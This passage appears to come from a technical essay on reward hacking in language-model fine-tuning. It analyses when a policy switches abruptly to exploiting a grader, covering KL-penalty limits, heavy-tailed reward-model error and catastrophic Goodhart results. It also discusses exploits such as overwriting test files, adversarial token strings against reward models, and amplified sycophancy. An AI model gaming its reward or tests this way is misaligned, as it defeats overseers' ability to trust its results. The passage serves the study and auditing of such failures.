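The policy with an average reward of 2.5 is a mixture of the two routes, and it comes from controlling the KL divergence instead of β. At the crossover in the example, the divergence per part jumps from 0.5 nats (the rate at x = 1) to 3.5 nats (the rate at x = 4). A developer who sweeps β sees the divergence and the reward jump together. But developers may monitor the divergence itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes explicit KL monitoring as one of the measures meant to limit the size of policy updates. Some training schemes also adjust β continually to hold the divergence at a target.

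Yang and colleagues prove that each KL budget has exactly one optimal policy, and that this policy is a tilt. At finite n, there is therefore a suitable λ even for a target between 0.5 and 3.5 nats per part. It lies very close to 1, where the tilted distribution contains both routes. If w is the share of error responses, the divergence per part is about 0.5 + 3w, so a target of c nats gives

w = (c − 0.5)/3,

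and an average reward of c + 0.5. The table compares this optimum with threshold conditioning at the same divergence, in the limit of large n.

| KL per part (nats) | Reward, KL target | Errors, KL target | Reward, threshold | Errors, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 17% | 1.41 | 0% |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 47% | 1.95 | 0% |
| 2.1 | 2.6 | 53% | 2.19 | 100% |
| 3.0 | 3.5 | 83% | 3.46 | 100% |
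| 3.5 | 4.0 | 100% | 4.0 | 100% |

The reward and the share of errors both rise linearly with the target, so the switch looks gradual even though the system has a first-order transition. Similarly, raising the temperature past zero degrees melts all the ice, but adding a fixed amount of heat at zero degrees melts only some of it. The two phases remain separate in the example, where individual responses have averages near 1 or near 4 and hardly ever near 2.5, which is true only of a mixture.

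The calculation assumes the controller can find the right λ. With 100 parts, targets of 1 and 3 nats per part require λ = 0.995 and λ = 1.005. A controller that changes β in steps of several percent would skip over this interval and could swing between mostly genuine and mostly cheating policies. Training may also stay in its starting state long after that state stops being optimal, which is called metastability. When prompts have different crossovers, the policy can also meet a target for average divergence with some prompts fully switched and others hardly changed.

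### What plays the part of n in a language model

In the theorems about language models, n is the number of tokens. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that independent tokens and additive rewards may not reflect complex real situations. Their experiments use small or randomly generated distributions, not trained language models, so they provide no evidence that real rewards behave this way.

Touchette and Harris (2011), in *Large deviation approach to nonequilibrium systems*, offer a more general test: look for a quantity that concentrates around definite values as the system grows. A sum of nearly independent terms concentrates in this way when divided by the number of terms. Dividing by the square root of that number leaves a distribution that keeps spreading out, and dividing by its square sends everything to zero. By this test, n is closer to the number of scored parts that vary nearly independently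 than to the number of tokens. The tests in a suite, the steps of an agent's task or the items on a marking scheme are reasonable candidates if their scores are added together. A reward model that gives a long answer a single score has no obvious n. The crossover formula still applies, but the switch won't necessarily become sharper for longer answers.

A growing reward gap is also not enough on its own. The position of the crossover also depends on the exploit's log-rarity, log(p_G/p_H), so what matters is how both quantities change with size:

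| Log-rarity of the exploit | Total reward gap | Crossover λ* | Width in λ | Width relative to λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to n | proportional to n | fixed | shrinks as 1/n | shrinks as 1/n |
| fixed | proportional to n | shrinks as 1/n | shrinks as 1/n | fixed |
| proportional to n | fixed | grows with n | fixed | shrinks as 1/n |
| fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |

Only the first row gives a first-order transition at a fixed, non-zero λ. The third row gives one if λ is measured in units of n, the natural scale when a grader averages the scores of the parts instead of adding them. The second row covers many of the exploits that worry developers most, because a single action can defeat every test at once. If the three-response example had 100 tests worth one point each, the crossover would move from λ = 23 to λ = 0.23 and its width would shrink from 22 to 0.22, so the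 switch would be just as gradual relative to its position.

The additive assumption fails when a grader gives reward only if every test passes. Passing honestly and overwriting the test file then earn the same reward, so changing λ cannot favour either, but changing the number of tests can. If an honest attempt passes each test independently with probability 90%, and the reference policy overwrites the test file in 0.1% of attempts, honest passes are more common than overwritten ones for up to 65 tests and less common from 66 onwards. Harder tasks can therefore favour the exploit even when optimisation strength stays the same.

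### How strongly the parts must depend on one another

In the Gaussian example, a single route applies to the whole response. Suppose instead that each part independently takes the error route with probability 22%. The share of parts that exploit the grader is then 22% at λ = 0, 50% at λ = 0.91, 56% at λ = 1 and 90% at λ = 1.52, however many parts there are. The rewards still add up across parts and the exploit still raises the reward, but the transition disappears because a response can now mix the routes in any proportion.

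Real text lies between these extremes, since what a model has already written affects what it writes next. The simplest model of this is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Tilting the chain means multiplying each transition probability by exp(λ × reward). The largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix gives the growth rate of Z, and ψ(λ) is the logarithm of that eigenvalue. ψ can have a kink only where a different eigenvalue becomes the largest.

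Cuesta and Sánchez, in *General non-existence theorem for phase transitions in one-dimensional systems*, show when a phase transition is impossible. If the chain has finitely many states and can get from any state to any other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the largest eigenvalue stays separate from the rest. The eigenvalue then varies smoothly with λ, so there is no transition at any finite λ. Balasundaram and Rameshwar assume a chain of this kind, so their model of language cannot have a first-order switch.

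Forbidden moves can restore the transition. Cuesta and Sánchez illustrate this with Kittel's zipper, a chain of links in which each link can open only if all the links before it are open. An open link has higher energy than a closed one but can take G orientations. For G greater than 1, two eigenvalues cross at a finite temperature and the zipper opens. For G = 1 there is no such temperature, so forbidden moves do not always produce a transition.

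A similar restriction can be added to the Gaussian example. Suppose that a response starts on the error route, continues on it with probability 22% at each part, and can never return once it has left. The eigenvalues cross at λ = 1, and the average reward under a tilt jumps from 1 to 4 as before. Threshold conditioning now behaves differently, because a response can exploit the grader for a while and then work honestly. As t rises from 1 to 4, the exploited fraction of each kept response grows steadily from 0 to 1. The rate function has a straight segment where the original had a dent. As Touchette points out, ψ has the same kink in both cases, so a sweep of λ cannot distinguish them.

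If a response can return to the exploit with even a tiny probability, the theorem applies again and there is no true phase transition. But if that probability is one in a million per part, the jump spreads over only about 0.003 units of λ. For responses of up to several hundred parts, finite length blurs the switch more than that.

The same reasoning limits how the theorem applies to actual language models. A standard output layer gives every token a non-zero probability, so a model with a fixed context window is formally a chain that can get from any state to any other. If its reward is a sum of local terms, it has no true phase transition in the limit of endless text. But the context window usually covers the whole response, so an early decision can influence every later part, and the limiting behaviour appears only at lengths far beyond those in use. Cuesta and Sánchez report that in one-dimensional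 physical systems, such long-range influence makes transitions possible when interactions between pairs weaken with distance no faster than the inverse square.

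## Judging whether reward-model error can become the dominant route

The routes so far have been separate classes of responses, such as solving a problem and overwriting its tests. A reward model usually errs by degree instead. It may score one answer slightly too high for its length and another far too high for an odd phrase, and a single high score can mix real quality with error. The decomposition that Kwa and colleagues use suits this case. Write the proxy reward of a response as

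U = V + X,

where V is true quality and X is error, and let both vary over responses from the reference policy. Error is the dominant route if most of a very high U usually comes from X.

### The cheapest way to reach a high score

If V and X are independent, the negative logarithms of their probability densities add up. The most likely way to reach a total t is therefore the split v + x = t for which this sum is lowest.

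If quality and error are independent and normal with mean 0 and variances σ_V² and σ_X², their joint negative log-density is v²/(2σ_V²) + x²/(2σ_X²), up to a constant. The most likely way to reach a total reward of t gives quality a fixed share of it, σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²). If the error has four times the variance of quality, a fifth of every additional point of reward is quality, whether t is 1 or 100. Most of the added reward is error, but quality keeps rising and there is no phase transition.

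Now keep the penalty v²/2 for quality and let an error of x ≥ 0 have penalty 3√x. The marginal penalty then rises with quality but falls with error. Either of two splits of t = v + x can have the smallest total penalty. One is pure quality, with penalty t²/2. The other is a mixed split, which is a local minimum where the two marginal penalties are equal, at v = 3/(2√x). The two splits have the same total penalty when x^(3/2) = 3, so x = 2.08, v = 1.04 and t = 3.12. As t passes 3.12, the quality part of the best split drops from 3.12 to 1.04. It keeps falling as t increases, because the marginal penalty for error falls as the error grows.

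| Total t | Quality, if error is normal with variance 1 | Quality, if error costs 3√x | Error, if error costs 3√x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.01 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 4.27 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.49 | 9.51 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.15 | 99.85 |

The table gives only the most likely split. At t = 3.12, two splits tie for most likely, and the negative log-density of the splits between them is at most 0.75 nats higher. The density there never drops below 47% of its peak, so the two cases are not clearly separated. The jump becomes sharp only if something scales up all the negative log-densities.

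### One large jump

A sum of many parts can do that. Brosset, Klein and colleagues (2020) study independent variables whose tail probability falls like exp(−q x^(1−ε)) in *Large deviations at the transition for sums of Weibull-like random variables*. Suppose n parts each have mean 0, variance 1 and a tail of exp(−3√x), and their total must be s n^(2/3). To leading order, the negative log-probability is n^(1/3) s²/2 if all the parts share the excess, and n^(1/3) × 3√s if one part supplies it alone. Both grow as n^(1/3), so the most likely combination is the one in the table, with the negative log-probabilities there multiplied by n^(1/3). Jansen (2024) finds the same balance in *Large deviations for the maximum and reversed order statistics of Weibull-like variables*, and proves that the rate function of the largest part is not convex.

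With 1,000 parts, the switch comes at a total of about 312. Just below that total, every part contributes about 0.31. Just above it, one part contributes about 208 and the other 999 share the remaining 104. Selecting for a high total produces this abrupt switch even though the parts are independent and identically distributed, with no choice of route linking them. The earlier result that such parts never cause a jump holds only for light tails. The switch is also hard to reach in this example, since only about one response in 10²¹ has such a high total.

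Probabilists call this the principle of a single big jump. Its standard setting is the class of subexponential distributions, for which P(X₁ + X₂ > t) / P(X₁ > t) tends to 2 as t grows. So when two independent draws have a very large sum, it is almost always because one of them is very large by itself. A lemma in *The principle of a single big jump* covers sums of variables with different distributions. If the error X is subexponential and the tail of the quality V is negligible beside it, P(V + X > t) / P(X > t) tends to 1, so the upper tail of the proxy reward is asymptotically the tail of the error.

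Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, identify when a sum's deviation is shared among its terms and when it comes from one large term (a single jump). For the distributions they study, a single jump always explains a large deviation when the tail index is below 2 and the variance is therefore infinite. When the variance is finite, the terms share moderate deviations, and one term dominates beyond a threshold.

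Whether one variable dominates a large sum depends on how the log-density curves, which is not quite the same as how fast the tail falls. Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, studies how two identically distributed variables divide a fixed sum d as d grows. Under mild conditions, they split it evenly if the log-density eventually curves downwards, and one accounts for nearly all of it if the log-density curves upwards. A density proportional to exp(−x − √x) therefore gives one dominant variable even though it falls faster than an exponential, while one proportional to exp(−x + √x) gives an even split despite its heavier tail.

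### Selecting responses above a threshold

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail probability falls more slowly than every exponential, so that exp(at) P(X > t) grows without limit for every a > 0. Examples include power laws, log-normal distributions and distributions whose tails fall like exp(−3√t). Distributions that are not heavy-tailed, such as the normal and exponential, are called light-tailed.

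Before their paper with Garriga-Alonso, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa worked out what threshold conditioning does to quality. The name of their post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Their theorem assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that X is subexponential. It also requires the tail of quality to be lighter than the tail of error by more than a linear factor, so that for some p > 1

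t^p P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0.

Then, as t increases, the average of V among responses with U ≥ t tends to its average among all responses. Quality may rise at first, but in the limit selection raises only the error.

The proof splits the range of V at −h(t) and h(t), where h(t) grows slowly with t. When V lies between these bounds, the tail of X near t is so flat that P(X > t − v) hardly depends on v, so selection leaves the distribution of V almost unchanged. The other ways to reach t contribute a vanishing amount, because a very negative V needs an even larger error X, a moderately large V and X together are less likely than one extreme value, and V near t is much rarer than X near t.

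The post also proves a converse. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero, as it does for normal or bounded error, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as t rises. Exponential error meets the conditions of neither theorem. If P(X > t) = exp(−t) and V is standard normal, the distribution of quality among the selected responses approaches a normal distribution with mean 1, so average quality rises by 1 and then levels off.

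Under independence, selection never lowers average quality below its starting point, so "catastrophic" here means only that optimisation achieves nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where over-optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, where it harms that goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

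### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa and colleagues' result for KL divergence needs fewer assumptions. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. They construct it by raising the probability of rewards above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. The divergence is at most about (c/t) log[1/P(X > t)] and tends to zero as t grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

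Suppose that P(X > t) = t⁻² for t ≥ 1. Errors above one million then have reference probability 10⁻¹². Give those responses a total probability of 0.001 and scale the rest down to make room. The divergence is

0.001 log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 log 0.999 ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats,

and the mean reward rises by at least 1,000, because each of those responses scores more than a million. Moving a probability of 10⁻⁵ to errors above 10⁸ gives at least the same gain for 0.00024 nats. If the error were standard normal, a gain of 1,000 would cost at least 500,000 nats.

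With heavy-tailed reward, the penalised objective therefore has no maximum for any β. Kwa and colleagues extend the argument to language models by reweighting whole responses according to their reward alone, which adds no further divergence. They also prove that if quality is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero divergence has nearly the same average quality as the reference. Such a policy would be hard to recognise from its outputs. In the example above, a sample of 100 responses would have about a 90% chance of containing no exploit, though rewards above a million would stand out in a training log.

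The crossover formula gives the same result in another form. Treat all responses with an error above t as one route. Its log-rarity is −log P(X > t) and its reward advantage is about t, so it overtakes ordinary responses near

λ = −log P(X > t) / t.

For the power law, the ratio is 0.00003 at t = 10⁶. For any heavy-tailed error, the ratio falls towards zero as t grows, so some part of the tail has overtaken at every positive λ. For exponential error it approaches a constant, and for normal error it grows with t.

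The theorem proves that bad policies with a high objective value exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will find them. Other policies also score arbitrarily well, and some of those may have high quality. The training dynamics would determine which kind of policy results.

The outcome is much better when the tails are light and the error is independent of quality. The factor exp(λU) is exp(λV) times exp(λX), so under independence the tilt acts on quality and error separately, and average quality can only rise with λ, whatever the error does. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper bound, it grows without limit as β approaches zero. (An optimum exists at every β only if the tails are lighter than every exponential.) An independent additive error, heavy-tailed or not, therefore cannot make true quality fall as λ rises with the reward fixed.

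Heavy-tailed error is harmful under a KL target. Suppose the grader caps the power-law error at one million and quality is standard normal. The cap makes a tilt possible, with a crossover at λ = 0.00003. As in the Gaussian example of the previous section, λ then stays near that value for every KL target up to roughly 27 nats. Average quality equals λ, so it barely changes while the exploit uses the whole KL budget.

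### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate a power law's exponent and should stabilise if the tail follows a power law. Pythia's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but random tokens are a poor substitute for samples from a reference policy.

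Sampling gives little information about extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method others had developed to attack safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward but have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama. That is far more divergence than the gains in the theorem require, although a better search might find sequences that need less.

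Newer evidence on ordinary text supports the same conclusion. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) shows histograms of 5,000 Skywork-Reward-V2 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition problem. In both, the bulk of the distribution is skewed and the upper tail closely follows a truncated normal curve, but two histograms are weak evidence for a general rule.

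Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To test heavier tails, they raised the absolute value of each score from a small reward model to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores. Under a KL penalty, the model's score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. The transformation fattens the tail, but it also strengthens the optimisation by enlarging every score above 1, and the experiment does not fully separate the two effects.

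In their other experiment, which needed no artificial transformation, a policy learned to attack Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by sending it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed an upper tail well above the normal benchmark, and the score of a separate reward model rose and then fell. This shows that training can reach parts of a reward model that ordinary text does not. But because the rewards came from runs that were optimising for them, they do not show that the reference distribution is heavy-tailed, as the theorem requires. A tail above the normal benchmark could also be exponential, and therefore light.

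Tail estimates are sensitive to the scale of the scores and to sample size. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) fitted the standard tail index to toxicity scores for the outputs of four language models. The index is positive for power laws, zero for exponential-like tails and negative for bounded ones. On the classifier's probability scale, the estimates were between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggests very heavy tails, but most of the fits failed a goodness-of-fit test. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, all four fits passed at the highest threshold, and the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

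An index near zero is also inconclusive, because log-normal tails and tails like exp(−3√x) have an index of zero but are heavy enough for the theorems on catastrophic Goodhart. Comparing the tail with an exponential distribution is more informative. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the quantiles of Starling's scores on Llama text against exponential quantiles, the curve bent downwards, as expected for a tail lighter than exponential.

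### Bounded scores, dependent errors and discrete exploits

A model with a finite context can write only finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this, and call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it over that range. The capped example above supports them, since a limit of one million formally changes the theorem's conclusion but leaves the crossover at 0.00003. However, the rewards from a grader that returns 0 or 1 are not even effectively heavy-tailed, because no error can exceed 1. Capping a reward with a larger range can also help, but it may hide real differences in quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would learn to ignore very large gains and losses.

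The weakest assumption in the light-tailed results is that error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the grader is unbiased, and both tails are light. Yet nearly all very high scores come from mediocre responses with large errors, so average quality stops improving as the score threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because selection favours the top of the −1 to 1 range. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, average quality would grow without limit, so making the grader more accurate on the best responses has made optimisation against it worse.

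If errors are largest on bad responses, selection can push quality below its starting point, and *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs such a case with an unbiased grader. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows non-zero covariance between quality and error. It finds that heavy-tailed error with light-tailed quality can then produce the strong form of the law, whereas under independence this combination produced only the weak form. It still classifies the case where both have light tails as benign. Covariance is a crude summary, however, because it is zero in the variance-4 example, where quality stalls.

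Dependence probably matters more than tail weight for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with small reward models found true quality falling under strong optimisation, which light-tailed independent error would not cause. They suggest that high-error responses tend to have features that people dislike. They also leave open the possibility that those reward models had heavier-tailed error.

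The additive model is least suited to discrete exploits. Overwriting a test file differs in kind from the small scoring errors in ordinary answers, so a curve fitted to those errors cannot predict how often the exploit occurs or how much reward it receives. A sample that misses a rare exploit can show only a smooth, light tail. The crossover formula does not need a tail model, but someone must first identify the class of responses that use the exploit.

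Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do this for sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief. Their theory uses the same averages of exp(λr) as the earlier calculation for rewards that vary within a route, and at small λ it reduces to comparing average rewards. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of prompts, agreement had the higher average score, so error was the better-rewarded route there without any heavy tail. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

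### What an auditor should measure

The central measurement is the average true quality of responses whose proxy reward exceeds t, assessed at increasing values of t by a trusted judge that plays no part in training. Average accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor substitute. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, explain that a small prediction error under the reference policy does not by itself control the value of the tilted policy, because the tilt magnifies errors where the reward is high. If the exploit in the three-route example is worthless, its score of 3 is all error. That error adds less than one millionth to the reward model's mean squared error, but the exploit still becomes the dominant route at λ = 6.9.

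The measurements have to reach as far into the tail as the optimisation will. Threshold conditioning with a divergence of 10 nats keeps the best one in 22,000 responses, so an auditor who wants 100 of them needs about 2.2 million samples from the reference policy. Sampling from partly trained policies can reach the same scores with fewer samples. The log-probability of each response under the reference policy is easy to compute and shows how rare that response was before training.

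An auditor can also use the judge's scores to check whether the error depends on quality, by comparing the error's spread among good, middling and bad responses. Testing only for average bias would miss the problem in the variance-4 example. If the spread is larger at lower quality, a light tail offers little reassurance.

The ratio −log P(U > t) / t, with U measured from its average, is more useful for judging the tail than a fitted index, because it approximates the λ at which scores above t overtake ordinary ones. A ratio that keeps falling as t rises is a warning. The auditor should compute the ratio on the scale that training uses. Converting probabilities to log-odds may repair a statistical fit, as it did for Zhou, but the converted scores reflect the policy's incentives only if training rewards log-odds. Any fitted index should be stable across nearby thresholds. By Zhou's calculation,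 detecting a difference of 0.1 between two indices takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold in each group, or about 31,000 prompts per group if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

Finally, the auditor should search for exploits and record each one's score advantage over good responses and its log-probability under the reference policy. The auditor can then use these numbers and the probability of the genuine route to calculate a crossover and compare it with the λ that training will use. Unlike sampling alone, a successful search gives an upper limit on the actual crossover, because many other strings may carry the same exploit, and the whole route is at least as likely as the string found.

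## Looking for a switch in measured reward curves

To test a calculated crossover, a developer can vary optimisation strength over a range that includes it and record which route the responses take at each setting.

One way to measure a reward curve is to reuse one large pool of reference responses for many values of λ or N. This takes little compute but misses any exploit that the pool doesn't contain. Another way, which takes more compute, is to train a separate policy for each value of β until its reward stops changing. Checkpoints from a single training run can't replace these separate policies, because they differ in training time, and a sudden change between them may only mean that the policy has just found an exploit.

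At each setting, the developer should record proxy reward, KL divergence, true reward and the share of responses taking each route, separately for each prompt. Proxy reward confirms that the optimisation is working, but it rises whichever route becomes dominant. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, which the nominal β does not. True reward shows whether quality has fallen, but a fall doesn't establish a switch, because genuine responses can also get gradually worse. Only the share of each route shows a switch directly. Measuring it requires labelling responses with a program or judge that isn't used in training.

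It also helps to measure the variance of the proxy reward. Under an exact tilt, this variance equals the rate at which the mean proxy reward rises with λ. When two routes are equally likely and their rewards differ by Δ, the variance is at least Δ²/4, so a switch appears as a peak in the variance. In the three-route example, the variance is about 0.14 at λ = 4 and λ = 5, but 1.0 at λ = 7.

The settings also have to be close together, since large steps can make a gradual change look like a jump. With odds of a million to one against the exploit, the change from 10% to 90% covers a range equal to 32% of λ*, so steps of 10% of λ* would put about three settings within that range.

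### How averages hide a switch

Averaging over prompts causes the opposite mistake. Suppose that the crossovers of a large set of prompts are spread evenly between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2, and that the exploit scores about 20 points more than the genuine route on each prompt. By the width formula, the error rate on each prompt rises from 10% to 90% as λ increases by 0.22. Suppose also that the true reward is λ for genuine responses, which improve with optimisation, and zero for exploits. The table compares a prompt with its crossover at 1.25, the middle of the range, with the average over all prompts.

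| λ | Errors, middle prompt | True reward, middle prompt | Errors, all prompts | True reward, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0.75 | 17% | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 1% | 0.99 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 1.25 | 50% | 0.63 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 0.01 | 67% | 0.50 |
| 1.75 | 100% | 0.00 | 83% | 0.29 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 0.00 | 98% | 0.05 |

The average share of errors rises from 10% to 90% over 1.2 units of λ, more than five times the range for any single prompt. Average true reward rises and falls smoothly, peaking at λ = 1, and no single prompt has a curve like this. On the middle prompt, true reward rises to about 1.05 and then falls almost to zero between λ = 1.1 and λ = 1.4.

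A histogram of the error share on each prompt can show switches that the average hides. At λ = 1.25, only about 15% of the prompts in this example have a share between 10% and 90%, and almost all responses to each of the other prompts take a single route. If every prompt had followed the average curve, they would all be at 50%. About 30 labelled responses per prompt are enough to tell these cases apart. One histogram is not conclusive, because the exploit may be available on only some prompts, so the developer has to follow the same prompts across settings of λ and see them move from one route to the other. Averaging over random seeds also blurs a switch if the runs switch at different strengths.

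### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes under optimisation. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimised policies against each proxy, using best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

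In both cases the gold reward rose smoothly, peaked and fell smoothly. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The paper calls them α and β, but its β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-N peak at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero when the divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value there.

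Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still held when they later ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, found that the reinforcement learning formula also described win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

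These results give little evidence about whether individual prompts switch abruptly, because neither formula has a parameter for abruptness, the curves average over prompts, and nobody sorted the responses into routes. Best-of-N is also poorly suited to detecting abrupt switches, because even on a single prompt, a top-scoring exploit takes over across a 22-fold range of N. That is 3.1 nats, nearly a third of the range that Gao and colleagues covered.

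They could have computed route shares from the same data with little extra work, because one pool of responses works for every N. If M responses are ranked from lowest to highest proxy reward, the i-th has the highest proxy reward in a random draw of N with probability C(i−1, N−1)/C(M, N), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the gold curve. Replacing each gold score with 1 for an error-route response and 0 for any other would give the error share at every N.

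The reinforcement learning curves show reward over the course of training, mostly without a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues did vary the penalty, the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward, which makes it a better common axis.

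### Why one turning point is weak evidence

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a general explanation for the single rise and fall. They rank responses by proxy reward, with the rank u scaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. Optimisation at strength θ changes this uniform distribution into a density p_θ(u), which is N u^(N−1) for best-of-N.

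Their theorem has two main conditions. For any two strengths, the ratio of the stronger density to the weaker one must rise with u, and so must the derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ. Best-of-N and exponential tilting meet both. The theorem concludes that for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as θ increases or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four regimes:

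- **Monotonic improvement:** true reward rises throughout.
- **Reward hacking:** it rises, then falls.
- **Reward grokking:** it falls, then rises.
- **Immediate decline:** it falls throughout.

As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose that true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.8 and for ranks above 0.99, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-N, the expected true reward is

0.8^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.99^N,

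which rises from 0.31 at N = 1 to 0.42 at N = 3, falls to 0.18 at N = 15, and then climbs towards 1. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that itself changes with θ. For best-of-N and exponential tilting, the conclusion does hold if true reward has at most one turning point as a function of proxy rank, for example if quality improves up to some rank and then declines. A measured curve with two turning points would therefore point to a more complicated relation between the rewards, perhaps with several exploits of different quality.

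Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule that predicts the regime from the slope of true reward at the lowest and highest ranks. The rule assumes that a sweep starts with all its probability on the lowest-ranked responses, but a real sweep starts from the reference policy. A weak tilt from the reference policy raises true reward if true and proxy reward have a positive covariance over the reference responses. At every later λ, a slightly stronger tilt raises true reward if the covariance over the tilted policy's responses is positive, and true reward is level where that covariance is zero. HedgeTune, a tuning method from the same paper, searches for this point.

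A turning point does not show that the favoured route changed abruptly. Abruptness depends on how much of the horizontal axis the change takes up, whereas stretching or compressing that axis never changes the number of turning points. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made true reward decline as proxy reward rose above a chosen percentile. If the mismatch covers the top 5% of responses, the chance that best-of-N selects one of them rises from 10% at N = 2 to 90% at N = 45. This change is gradual even though the mismatch has a sharp cutoff and there is no averaging over prompts.

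The five-output example from Wahi changes just as gradually under tilting. True reward peaks near λ = 6, where the two low-quality outputs together have 31% of the probability. At λ = 20 they have only 80%. The first crossover, between the good output and the milder exploit, is 37 units of λ wide, more than the whole sweep. Even so, the true reward curve has the single peak that people associate with reward hacking.

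### Best-of-N, PPO and GRPO against the optimum

For each KL divergence there is a highest possible expected reward, and the tilted distributions trace out this frontier as λ varies. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured how close common methods come to it. They show that the gain in reward at the optimum is

β [KL(π_λ‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π_λ)].

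This follows from writing log(π_λ/π₀) as λr − log Z, averaging it under each policy and subtracting one average from the other. They plotted the frontier without training anything, using a covariance formula and 10,000 responses per prompt from the reference policy.

The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and giving safe answers to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-N, with N up to 10,000, lay on or near the frontier at every KL divergence. The two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it throughout, even in the best runs from an extensive search over training settings.

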